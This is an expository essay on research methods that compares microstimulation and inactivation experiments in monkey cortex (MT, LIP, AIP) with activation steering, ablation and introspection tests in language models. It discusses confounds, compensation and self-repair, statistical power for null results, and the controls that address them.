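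In *Effects of Microstimulation in the Anterior Intraparietal Area during Three-Dimensional Shape Categorization*, Verhoef, Vogels and Janssen (2015) trained two monkeys to judge whether a surface made of dots was convex or concave. The monkeys answered whenever they were ready, by looking left for convex or right for concave. Difficulty depended on stereo-coherence, the percentage of dots that lay on the curved surface. On a random half of trials, the researchers stimulated the anterior intraparietal area (AIP) with 35 µA. AIP is a part of parietal cortex where some neurons respond more to one of the two shapes.

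In the first monkey, the current had the effect that the neurons' tuning predicted. Across 16 sites with a shape preference, it shifted choices toward the preferred shape by an average of 10.2% stereo-coherence. At 23 sites without a preference, it had no consistent effect. The second monkey was different:

| Stimulated sites in the second monkey | Number of sites | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| AIP, with a shape preference (25 convex, 3 concave) | 28 | 7.2% toward concave |
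| AIP, without a shape preference | 19 | 7.2% toward concave |
| Inferior temporal cortex, with a shape preference | 8 | 12% toward the preferred shape |

If the researchers had stimulated only the three concave-preferring sites in this monkey's AIP, the shift would have matched the neurons' preference, and they might have concluded that the monkey's judgments relied on those neurons. But stimulating the other AIP sites also shifted choices toward "concave", whatever the neurons there preferred. After finishing the AIP experiment, the researchers stimulated the temporal sites and found that current could still bias this monkey's choices toward the shape the neurons preferred.

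To find the source of the bias, Verhoef and colleagues used a task without shapes. Two targets appeared 8 to 150 ms apart, and the monkey had to look at whichever came first. Stimulating the second monkey's AIP had the same effect as showing the right-hand target, which stood for "concave" in the shape task, 43 ms earlier. When the researchers returned to the shape task but placed the targets above and below the image, the average bias toward "concave" disappeared, and no shift toward the preferred shape replaced it.

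The current may have drawn the monkey's attention to one side or changed how much evidence it needed for one answer, rather than acting directly on eye movements. In two sessions, even 200 µA did not make the monkey move its eyes while it looked at a fixed point.

The first monkey also had a bias toward the right-hand target in the timing task, equivalent to 8.7 ms, but this can't explain its choices about shape. At two of the three convex-preferring sites that the researchers tested in both tasks, the current pushed the monkey toward the left target when it judged shape and toward the right target when it judged timing, so the side bias opposed the effect on shape.

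Kumar, Mergan and Vogels (2022), in *It is not just the category*, found a similar mixture of effects in a patch of temporal cortex that responds strongly to images of bodies. Current there affected choices between animals and objects, but also between faces and objects and between houses and objects, although they had expected a much larger effect on the animal choices. In all three tasks, the object target appeared below the center of the screen and the other target above it, so a bias toward one position could have altered all three kinds of choice.

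The researchers therefore moved the targets and later swapped left and right. The effect of the current depended on the task, the side of the screen a target was on, and the category of the image. In the one monkey they tested for this, it also depended on the electrode's position to within millimeters, which is evidence against a general disturbance. The current in the two-choice tasks was 150 µA, far stronger than in most of the MT experiments, so some of the complexity may come from activating a larger area.

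In language models, a steering vector can favor a particular word or answer letter. Swapping the labels separates this from an effect on content. Let $c$ be the vector's push toward the content of the honest option, and $b$ its push toward the letter A. If the two pushes add, the log-odds of choosing the honest option change by

$$\Delta Q_A = c + b, \qquad \Delta Q_B = c - b$$

when that option is A and B, respectively. Suppose steering raises the log-odds by 1.5 when the honest option is A and by 0.3 when it is B. Then $c$ is 0.9 and $b$ is 0.6, and a researcher who always listed the honest option first would overstate the effect on content by two-thirds. Swapping the labels doesn't expose a preference for particular words within the options, so a careful researcher also rewords them.

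### Noticing the intervention

A monkey that felt the current might answer differently simply because it had noticed something odd. Cicmil and Krug argue against this using a side effect that Daniel Salzman and colleagues described in 1992. Once the researchers began stimulating MT, the monkeys' choices on trials without current became biased toward the direction opposite to the one the stimulated neurons preferred. This "null choice bias" was absent when the monkeys were tested without stimulation.

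Salzman and colleagues explained the monkeys' bias against the direction that stimulation favored as probability matching. The two directions were correct about equally often, so the monkeys tended to give each answer about equally often over the whole session. When current at an "up" site produced extra "up" answers, the monkeys compensated by leaning toward "down" on every trial.

Suppose the current adds 1 to the log-odds of "up". At zero coherence, the share of "up" choices would then be:

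| What the monkey does | Trials without current | Trials with current |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no correction | 50% | 73% |
| Leans toward "down" by 0.5 on every trial | 38% | 62% |
| Leans toward "down" by 1 on trials with current only | 50% | 50% |

The last strategy would earn the most reward because it cancels the current's effect and leaves the other trials alone, but the monkey would have to know when the current is on. The monkeys' choices resembled the middle row, which suggests that they couldn't tell trials with current from trials without it.

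This argument assumes that a monkey able to tell stimulated trials from unstimulated ones would have used that ability. A control experiment in *Reward modulates the effect of visual cortical microstimulation on perceptual decisions* (Cicmil, Cumming and colleagues, 2015) casts doubt on that assumption. A monkey judged which way a cylinder made of moving dots was rotating. On half the trials, the researchers changed the dots' binocular disparity to favor one direction of rotation, instead of applying current. They marked those trials by turning all the dots from black to white, and rewarded only the answer that would have been correct without the change in disparity.

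After 45,000 training trials, the added disparity still shifted the monkey's choices, even though the color indicated exactly when to discount it. A monkey may therefore notice an intervention and still fail to correct for it. The better evidence that monkeys don't notice the current in MT is that they normally need thousands of training trials to learn to detect weak currents there, and experimenters usually move to a new site each day.

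The null choice bias also means that trials without current don't show the monkey's ordinary behavior. In *Electrical Microstimulation of the Pulvinar Biases Saccade Choices and Reaction Times*, a study of a structure deep in the brain, two monkeys chose the left target on 44% and 40% of trials before stimulation began. Once the researchers mixed in trials with current, the monkeys chose it on 29% and 26% of the trials without current. Comparing the two kinds of trial within a session still works if the bias is the same on both. In the middle row of the table, they still differ by 1 in log-odds, but comparing the 62% with the 50% from before stimulation would make the current's effect look half as large.

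### Asking a model whether it noticed

A researcher can ask a language model directly whether it detects an intervention. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) told several Claude models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations, and asked whether they detected one. To make the vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey took the model's activation on a request to talk about bread and subtracted its average activation on requests to talk about other words. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials. The released models never falsely reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

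A vector that simply made "yes" more likely could produce some of these reports. Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and found no increase in "yes" answers. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) uses similar control questions, such as whether the Earth is flat. It also includes a test in which the model must identify which of two sentences contains the injection, so a bias toward "yes" can't improve its accuracy.

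A control question may not rule out a general bias toward "Yes". *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) used the control question "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" Across several injection layers and strengths, the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" on this question averaged −0.006 and correlated at 0.999 with the log-odds of "Yes" on the detection question. The researchers concluded that the model had no general bias toward "Yes". But log-odds near zero mean that the two answers were about equally likely, when a model working normally should strongly favor "No". A general bias would also produce the near-perfect correlation. Comparing the log-odds on both questions before and after the injection would show whether the vectors had pushed the model toward "Yes" on each.

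In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a single "yes" direction could explain detection in Gemma3-27B. If it could, at most one of a vector and its exact opposite should trigger a report. They built vectors from the difference between two concepts that the model detected relatively often, and for 23.3% of these pairs, both the vector and its opposite triggered reports. A bias toward "yes" along one direction may contribute to detection, but it can't fully explain it.

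They also found that the reports depend on training. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The assistant version made no false claims, but it also missed most injections at moderate strength. Ablating the direction associated with refusing requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false positives from 0% to 7.3%. A model that denies noticing anything may therefore have been trained to deny it. Training can also improve detection itself. In *Training Introspective Behavior*, Fonseca Rivera (2025) raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 0.4% to 85%, much as practice lets monkeys detect weak currents.

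Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect that something was unusual after an intervention, even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept involved. They tended to guess common, concrete concepts. A steered model might likewise change its behavior because its activations are unusual, whatever the vector represents. To check, a researcher can steer with vectors of the same length for unrelated concepts. If these have the same effect, the intended concept probably isn't responsible.

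### Reward and effort

The same current can also have a different effect when the subject has more to gain from answering correctly. In the main experiment by Cicmil and colleagues, two monkeys did the cylinder task while the researchers stimulated MT at 20 µA. The available reward grew after consecutive correct answers, and the largest reward was twice the average of the smaller ones. At the 28 sites where the current significantly biased choices toward the neurons' preferred rotation, it had less influence when the reward was large:

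| Median shift caused by the current | Smaller reward | Largest reward |
|---|---|---|
| In degrees of binocular disparity | 0.0093° | 0.0064° |
| Relative to the monkey's threshold | 0.88 | 0.67 |

In the diffusion model, current in MT adds an amount $u$ to the drift, so the log-odds are $2A(kC + u)$, where $C$ is now the cylinder's disparity. The current changes the log-odds by $2Au$, which has the same effect as adding $u/k$ of disparity. If the monkey becomes more sensitive to the dots, $k$ increases, so the equivalent disparity shrinks while the change in log-odds stays the same. If the monkey decides on less evidence, $A$ decreases, which reduces the change in log-odds without affecting the equivalent disparity.

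Both measures fell. In the fitted model, sensitivity rose with the largest reward by 38% in one monkey and 80% in the other, while the distance to the bounds fell by 21% and 38%, respectively.

The monkeys received the largest rewards only after a run of correct answers, so they may have been paying the most attention on those trials. Cicmil and colleagues checked this by separating stretches of good and poor performance and found that reward mattered in both. They also considered whether the monkeys noticed the current and resisted it more when the reward was larger. In the control with white dots, where the added disparity was easy to notice, a larger reward improved the monkey's accuracy but did not significantly reduce the effect of the disparity.

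Researchers who compare two sites therefore need to keep the rewards the same. Otherwise a site may look weak only because the monkey was trying harder that day.

A language model's prompt might have an effect similar to that of a juice reward in an animal experiment. An instruction to read a passage carefully could make the model rely more on the passage, so that the same steering vector changes fewer answers. The control is to test every vector and layer on the same prompts with the same instructions, and to report how the model answers them without steering.

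### What the answer format can hide

In 2002, Nichols and Newsome let monkeys report any direction of motion, rather than just two, by looking at a point on a ring around the dots. On some trials, the researchers also stimulated MT neurons whose preferred direction differed from the dots' direction.

The monkeys often reported a direction between the two, even when the two directions were far apart. When the directions were nearly opposite, the two signals seemed to compete instead. The current also influenced reports when the motion was as strong as the display allowed. A two-choice task can easily miss such an effect, because the monkey already answers correctly nearly every time when the motion is that strong.

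Suppose the dots move right, the current biases the monkey toward "up", and the monkey sees motion halfway between them, at 45°. If it can answer only "left" or "right", it will say "right" with or without the current, and the site will look like a null site. If it can answer only "right" or "up", it will give each answer about half the time. A monkey that saw rightward motion on half the trials and upward motion on the rest would produce the same result. Only the free reports can show whether the monkey combined the two signals on each trial or followed one on some trials and the other on the rest.

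Liu and Wang (2008), in *A Common Cortical Circuit Mechanism for Perceptual Categorical Discrimination and Veridical Judgment*, simulated both kinds of task with a network of 2,560 model neurons. The simulated reports fell between the two directions when the directions were close, and matched one or the other when they were far apart. At intermediate angles, the reports fell between the directions on some trials and matched one of them on others, which averaging across trials would hide.

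Nichols and Newsome also found effects when monkeys answered by hand. This makes it less likely that current in MT merely pulls the eyes toward one target, as current in the second monkey's AIP may have done.

Answer format matters in language models too. In one version of his experiment, Lindsey didn't mention injections and only asked Claude Opus 4.1, "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" Injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%. The full responses suggested real awareness of the injection in only 2 of 50 trials, but a researcher who recorded only yes or no would think the model often noticed it.

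### Choosing the best of many settings

Sometimes an apparent effect is only luck. Suppose a researcher tries 32 layers at 5 strengths each, which makes 160 settings, and scores each on 100 prompts. Without steering, the model shows the behavior half the time. If no setting has any real effect and the scores are independent, each score has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 5 \text{ percentage points}$$

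The highest of 160 such scores will be about 2.7 standard errors above average, so the best setting will appear to raise the behavior from 50% to about 63%. That result looks convincing by itself, because a useless setting chosen in advance would score at least 63 out of 100 less than 1% of the time. To keep the chance of a false positive across all 160 attempts below the usual 5%, the researcher would have to require at least 68 out of 100. A useless setting should score about 50% when retested on fresh prompts.

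Real scores are rarely independent, because steering at neighboring layers often produces similar answers to the same prompts. This makes the best score less inflated. With greedy decoding, a vector too weak to change any answer would also score the same as no steering.

Selecting sites has a similar effect in brain experiments. The 28 sites in the reward experiment were selected from 48 because the current had worked there, so their average shift overstates the current's typical effect. The selection is less of a problem for the effect of reward, because the researchers compared large and small rewards at the same sites and got the same statistical result when they included all 48.

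### A list of controls

No single control tests all of these explanations. For example, reversing a vector's sign should reverse its effect if the effect depends on the vector's direction. Lindsey found that reversed concept vectors triggered reports of an injection about as well as the originals, so those reports can't depend only on moving the model's activations toward the concept.

Random vectors of the same size as the intended vector show how much a disturbance of that size can change the model's behavior. Their effects vary, so one isn't enough. If the intended vector were no different from 99 random ones, it would have only a 1% chance of having the largest effect. Vectors for other concepts are often a harder test, since later layers may respond more to them than to random directions. When Lindsey injected random vectors, they had to be larger than concept vectors to trigger any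 reports, and even then they did so on only 9 of 100 trials.

| Control | In the brain | In a language model | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interleaved sham runs | Trials without current, in random order | Runs with $\alpha = 0$, mixed with steered responses before anyone grades them | Changes over time and biased grading |
| Random vectors of equal length | Sites without the relevant tuning, at the same current | Many random vectors, plus vectors for unrelated concepts | Effects of any disturbance of that size |
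| Reversed sign | Sites that prefer the opposite answer | $-\alpha v$ in place of $\alpha v$ | A bias or loss of ability that doesn't depend on direction |
| Nearby sites | The electrode moved by 100 to 250 µm | Other layers, attention heads or token positions | Effects that don't depend on the chosen site |
| Unrelated tasks | Choosing between targets with nothing else to judge, or with the targets swapped | Unrelated yes-or-no questions, and the same question with its labels swapped | A preference for one response |
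| Fresh test data | New sessions at sites chosen beforehand | Prompts that played no part in choosing the vector, layer or strength | Lucky settings |

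## What does it mean when an intervention has no effect?

When an intervention leaves behavior unchanged, it is tempting to conclude that the site has nothing to do with that behavior. But the same result can have several other causes, and telling them apart takes further tests:

| Possible reason for a null | Example | A test that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Later stages do not use the activity at the site | Some depth-tuned MT sites, when the monkey judges direction | A task in which the activity should matter |
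| Other parts of the system compensate | Silencing LIP, after a few hundred trials | Separate results for the earliest trials |
| The strength, moment or direction was wrong | Current in inferior temporal cortex before the image's signal arrives | Several strengths and times, and both signs of a steering vector |
| The researcher measured the wrong behavior | A subthalamic site where current changed only response times | A second measure or task |
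| The test was too weak | A small shift in choices, with 200 trials per condition | More trials |

Neuroscientists have argued over most of these explanations for LIP. Electrically stimulating LIP slightly shifts monkeys' choices about motion, but silencing it has sometimes had no measurable effect on the same kind of choice.

### Adding activity and removing it

The two LIP results don't contradict each other, because adding activity tests whether it is sufficient to change a behavior, while removing it tests whether the behavior needs it. Suppose a behavior depends on components A and B:

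| How the behavior depends on A and B | Switch on A when both are off | Switch off A when both are on |
|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | Behavior appears | No change |
| Both are needed | No change | Behavior disappears |

Each intervention has no effect in one of the two cases, even though A contributes to the behavior in both. A researcher may therefore have to try both interventions to show that A contributes.

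The same two tests apply to steering. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) says a direction that reliably controls a behavior should induce it when added and suppress it when ablated. Adding a direction may induce the behavior even though ablating it doesn't suppress the behavior, if the model has other ways to produce it.

### Silencing MT and LIP

*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) compared the two areas in the same two monkeys. The monkeys watched a patch of 19 small striped elements for about a second. Some drifted together, and the monkeys reported the overall direction by looking at one of two targets.

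The recordings suggested that LIP was closer to the decision than MT. Choice probability measures how well an observer could predict the monkey's choice from one neuron's activity when the display is the same every time, where 0.5 is chance. It averaged 0.54 in MT and 0.70 in LIP.

The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that silences cell bodies but not passing fibers, and compared the monkeys' performance with and without it. When they silenced MT neurons, they placed the motion in the part of the visual field that those neurons represent. When they silenced LIP neurons, they placed one of the two targets in the part that those neurons represent.

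| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Average choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with muscimol | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

Silencing MT made the monkeys much worse at the task, but only when the motion was in the affected part of the visual field. Silencing LIP did not significantly change their sensitivity or bias.

Poor technique is an unlikely explanation for the LIP result. Electrodes beside the injection confirmed that the neurons had stopped firing, over an estimated radius of at least 2.5 mm. In a free-choice task, where the monkeys could look at either of two flashed targets for a reward, silencing LIP made them choose the target on the side opposite the injection about 9% less often. In six further sessions, the researchers put both targets on the affected side, so that LIP in the other hemisphere could not easily take over,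 and still found no clear change in motion judgments.

We can estimate from the reported test statistics which effects this null result excludes. The 95% interval for the loss of sensitivity runs from about −2%, a slight gain, to 9%, so the experiment rules out anything like the deficit in MT. It constrains bias much less. The average sideways shift was only 0.4%, but its interval extends roughly 10 points in each direction. Stimulating LIP had shifted choices by only 1% to 2% coherence. Although the two studies measured motion strength differently, this experiment could easily have missed a bias that small.

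Katz and colleagues concluded that LIP's decision-related activity does not appear to be critical for these judgments, and may come from feedback or extensive training. They also noted that current in LIP can excite connected areas, so the earlier stimulation effect might have arisen elsewhere. But they did not rule out that LIP contributes alongside other areas that can support the judgments without it.

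### Deficits that fade

Six years later, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, found evidence of such compensation. They first mapped the LIP neurons that keep firing while a monkey waits to make an eye movement, which covered an area of cortex 6 to 10 mm by 3 to 7 mm. They then silenced this whole area in one hemisphere of each monkey, using muscimol in three monkeys and, in a fourth, a drug that activated an engineered receptor in the neurons. Two monkeys judged which way random dots were moving, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first.

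In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four monkeys became biased against the target on the side opposite the silenced LIP. In sessions with a clear early bias, the monkeys initially got about 60% of trials right when that target was correct, and 80% to 100% when the other target was correct. The difference shrank and had nearly disappeared by trial 500. It also shrank from one session to the next in the three monkeys that received muscimol.

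The neurons stayed silent throughout, so the drug had not worn off. When the researchers offered a treat on each side at the end of the experiment, two of the monkeys still strongly preferred the one on the unaffected side, so they had compensated in the decision task but not in general.

Fading within a session can explain only part of the 2016 null result. Sessions in that study had a median of 409 trials. If a bias shrank steadily to zero over 500 trials, its average over the first 409 would still be 59% of its initial size. Katz and colleagues also looked for fading within and across sessions and found no sign of it, even in 13 sessions where they tested the monkeys while still infusing the drug.

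Jeurissen and colleagues give more weight to the volume of tissue silenced. They silenced about 1.5 times as much cortex as the earlier injections had, and suspect that those injections left enough relevant neurons active to weaken the effect and speed up compensation. The earlier display may also have encouraged monkeys to judge from a few conspicuous elements instead of adding up evidence over time. No experiment has separated these explanations by varying only the volume or only the display.

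Brain scans can hint at where compensation comes from. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates*, a review, describes an experiment in which muscimol in LIP biased monkeys against targets on one side. When they chose such a target anyway, several areas in both hemispheres were more active than usual. This extra activity may have compensated for the loss of LIP, but the evidence is only correlational.

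### The behavior that a researcher measures

Whether LIP seems to matter also depends on the task. *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus* reports no effect on judgments of number. It also notes that silencing LIP does not delay eye movements to a remembered location. Silencing LIP does slow monkeys when they search a display without moving their eyes. A researcher who tested only eye movements to remembered locations might have concluded that the injection had failed.

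The placement of the stimulus may matter too. Katz and colleagues put a target, rather than the motion stimulus, in the part of the visual field affected by the drug, and suggested testing the reverse arrangement. David Freedman's laboratory has since concentrated on LIP's role in judging the stimulus. According to *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions*, the laboratory's inactivation experiments showed that LIP has a causal role in evaluating task-relevant stimuli.

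Silencing a different area can have a clear effect on the same stage of a decision. In *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, using muscimol to silence the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements, slowed choices of the target on the affected side. A fitted diffusion model accounted for the slowing with a 31.9% increase in the evidence needed for that choice.

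### Suppressing a few MT neurons

Compensation can also hide the contribution of neurons in MT, which is clearly important for judging motion. Fetsch and colleagues gave MT neurons in two monkeys a light-sensitive protein that silences them, then shone red light on small clusters of neurons with similar preferred directions. They turned the light on in half the trials, and the monkeys could again take a sure bet when they were unsure.

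If these neurons provide evidence for their preferred direction, silencing them should make monkeys choose it less often. It should also lower confidence when the dots move in that direction and raise it when they move the other way. Both effects appeared, but only when the light cut activity by more than about 45%. On those trials it shifted choices by 2.1% coherence and confidence by 2.9%. Most sessions showed no reliable effect when analyzed as a whole.

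The researchers then separated the trials by when they occurred and how long the dots were visible. These are the shifts in the expected direction, for trials on which the light cut activity by at least 25%:

| Trials | Shift in choices | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| First 500 in a session | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| Later in a session | 0.7% | −0.1% |
| Dots visible for a short time (under about 350 ms) | 4.7% | 5.7% |
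| Dots visible for longer | 0.6% | −0.4% |

The comparison of short and long displays uses only the first 500 trials of each session. No effect was significant in the rows for later trials and longer displays.

In the sessions used to compare early and late trials, the light reduced activity by 28% in early trials and by 40% in late ones, so it was still working. Activity at the start of the display also fell equally on short and long trials. Since the monkey couldn't know in advance how long the dots would last, its brain must have made up for the missing spikes within a few hundred milliseconds.

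Ordinary learning from reward is an unlikely cause, because the monkeys earned rewards about 4% more often with the light on. Fetsch and colleagues suggest that downstream areas treated the unusually quiet neurons as unreliable and drew on others, at first only partway through a trial and eventually from its start. They call this account speculative, but it fits the finding that muscimol in MT impaired performance throughout a session. A small spot of light leaves most of MT intact, whereas a large injection leaves few nearby neurons to take over.

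Biases caused by microstimulation may be harder to compensate for than those caused by silencing neurons. In one monkey's data from the 2014 confidence experiment, the effects of microstimulation stayed stable throughout a session. But other researchers have seen such effects fade, and microstimulation and silencing differ in more than whether they add or remove spikes.

### Self-repair in language models

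Language models can also make up for missing components within a single pass through their layers. Researchers first saw this in GPT-2 Small on a single task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) then found it in a 7-billion-parameter model by comparing two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when a researcher ablates the layer and lets later layers respond.

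The researchers expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct one, because ablation could also damage later layers that rely on the missing output. Across 1,209 prompts about facts, the total effect was usually smaller. When they ablated an attention layer near the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the same thing for single attention heads on ordinary text:

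$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2. Then $\Delta\text{DE} = -0.5$, $\Delta\text{logit} = -0.2$, and later components have made up the other 0.3.

Some self-repair comes from other components doing more of the same job, and some comes from components that normally work against the missing one doing less. In GPT-2 Small, three heads help to complete a sentence with the right name by copying it from earlier in the text. Two later heads normally make copied words less likely. When the copying heads were missing, these two had less copying to suppress, so they suppressed less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that they accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

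Part of the repair is a side effect of rescaling. Ablating a head often makes the residual stream slightly shorter, so rescaling enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, the ablated head contributed 0.5 of it, and rescaling enlarges the rest by 2%. The new logit is $1.02 \times 9.5 = 9.69$, so the loss is 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they warn against treating the figure as precise.

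Self-repair also varied greatly from token to token. It sometimes overcompensated, and the model predicted better without the head. Averaged over many texts, though, it was incomplete, so ablation still identifies most of the important components. Researchers are most likely to wrongly dismiss the borderline ones.

A model's compensation for an intervention resembles the rapid recovery in MT more closely than the compensation in LIP. The monkeys' compensation in LIP developed over hundreds of trials, but a model compensates no better on the thousandth prompt than on the first.

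### Layers that oppose a push

Later layers might cancel an added vector as well as replace a missing component. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The average cosine between neighboring layers' contributions was about −0.2. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show this pattern.

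When the researchers amplified one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. The response depended on direction. If a layer responds to a small push $\alpha v$ by adding $\lambda \alpha v$, the push that remains is

$$\alpha v + \lambda \alpha v = (1+\lambda)\,\alpha v$$

In Llama 3.1 8B, $\lambda$ was near −1 for many of the strongest directions in the previous layer's output and near 0.5 for another group. A push of length 10 would shrink to about 0 along a direction in the first group and grow to about 15 along one in the second. Two steering vectors of equal length could therefore have very different effects, even if the model normally uses both directions.

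This may help explain why steering often needs such large coefficients. Patrawala and colleagues found that the correction began to weaken once they had more than doubled a layer's contribution, so a strong intervention might have an effect where a weak one doesn't. But they amplified the layers' own contributions and didn't test steering vectors, so the connection is still a hypothesis. A researcher could test it by choosing steering vectors with different values of $\lambda$ and comparing their dose-response curves.

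### Recovery while writing

A steered model can also start to show the intended effect and then stop. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* steered five models toward topics unrelated to the question, at every token they generated. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate a probability while a feature for body positions steered it. It began writing about standing and sitting, said it had made a mistake, and then gave a mostly relevant explanation while the steering was still on.

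The 70-billion-parameter model restarted in this way in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses, and the new attempt was better in about half of those cases. Its overall recovery rate was therefore 3.8%, compared with less than 1% in the four smaller models. None of the models restarted in 7,892 responses without steering. Recovery was most common at intermediate steering strengths, since weak steering left little to correct and strong steering made the text repetitive.

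The model doesn't need to detect the steering itself to restart, since reading its own off-topic text is evidently enough. When the researchers gave an unsteered copy the off-topic opening to continue, it restarted more often than the steered model did (7% to 13.5% versus 2% to 3% in a matched comparison).

It is harder to explain why the steered model stays on topic after correcting itself. Its continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no opening text, 30.4 after an ordinary on-topic passage, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The text of the correction may simply be better at keeping the model on topic, or making the correction may engage something in the model that resists the steering.

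Explicit restarts are too rare to explain most failures of steering, but the judge didn't count models that drifted back to the topic without comment. Because a model can recover partway through a response, the result also depends on which part a researcher scores. Someone who read only the last paragraph could conclude that a steering vector had no effect when it had changed the first three. Scoring successive parts of the response separately would reveal the early effect.

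### What a null can exclude

Even when nothing compensates, a real effect can be too small for the experiment to detect. Suppose a monkey chooses "up" on about half of $n$ trials with current and half of $n$ trials without it. If the trials are independent, the 95% interval for the difference extends on either side by

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{n} + \frac{0.25}{n}}$$

| Trials per condition | 95% interval around the measured difference |
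|---|---|
| 200 | ±9.8 percentage points |
| 800 | ±4.9 |
| 5,000 | ±2.0 |

With 200 trials per condition, an observed difference of zero is compatible with a true effect of almost 10 percentage points in either direction. In the fitted model, current in LIP raised monkey B's choices of one target from 50% to 58% at zero motion coherence. An experiment with 200 such trials per condition would miss an effect of this size about 60% of the time. Fitting the whole psychometric function makes the effect easier to detect because it also uses the trials at other motion strengths.

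Language model experiments can be much more precise with the same number of prompts, because each prompt serves as its own control. Suppose steering switches 12 of 200 answers to the intended option and 8 away from it. The net change is 2 percentage points, with an interval of about ±4.4 instead of ±9.8. Measuring the log-odds of each answer reveals even smaller effects, including ones that don't change any answer.

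A researcher should decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, so that a null result can be interpreted. If this is 5 points, a confidence interval from −2 to +4 rules out any effect large enough to matter, while an interval from −8 to +11 leaves the question open, even though neither result is statistically significant. An interval from +1 to +4 shows a real effect that is too small to matter for the purpose at hand.

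The smallest effect of interest should also determine the number of trials. Katz and colleagues chose to run at least as many trials as similar studies had. That was ample for detecting a loss like the one in MT, but matching earlier studies does not establish how small a bias the experiment could detect.

### Positive controls

A narrow interval around zero means little if the intervention never reached its target. A positive control checks for this by using the same intervention in a test where it should have an effect if it is working. The free-choice task was the positive control for LIP. In a model, a coding mistake can leave the activations unchanged, so the simplest control is to check that the intervention changed them at the site and in later layers. The researcher can then patch in the whole residual stream from another prompt, or show that the same vector works at another layer.

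The control effect should be about as hard to detect as the effect being tested. A 9% change in free choices shows that muscimol affected LIP, but not that the experiment could have detected a bias in motion judgments equivalent to 2% coherence. Across sessions, the size of the free-choice effect did not predict the size of any change in motion judgments. A better control for a small effect is another small effect of known size, such as the effect of adding a few points of coherence to the dots or a few examples to a prompt.

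### Nulls that nobody publishes

Researchers have less reason to write up a site where nothing happened than one where something did. Suppose 20 teams each test a site with no influence, using the usual 5% threshold. On average, one of them will find a significant effect. If only that team publishes, readers will see its positive result and none of the other 19 results.

This leaves the maps of effective sites incomplete for both brains and models. A site may be missing because nobody has tested it, or because several teams tried it and saw no effect. Steering papers often report only the best layer from a sweep, or test only layers near the middle, so readers can't tell whether the other layers failed or went untested. Publishing every setting, with its interval and positive control, would take little extra work because the researcher has already run the tests.

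Null results can also lead to discoveries when researchers keep them in the data. DeAngelis and Newsome found that some monkeys seemed to ignore depth-tuned neurons. The pattern was visible only because the researchers had measured the tuning of every MT site, including those where the current did nothing.
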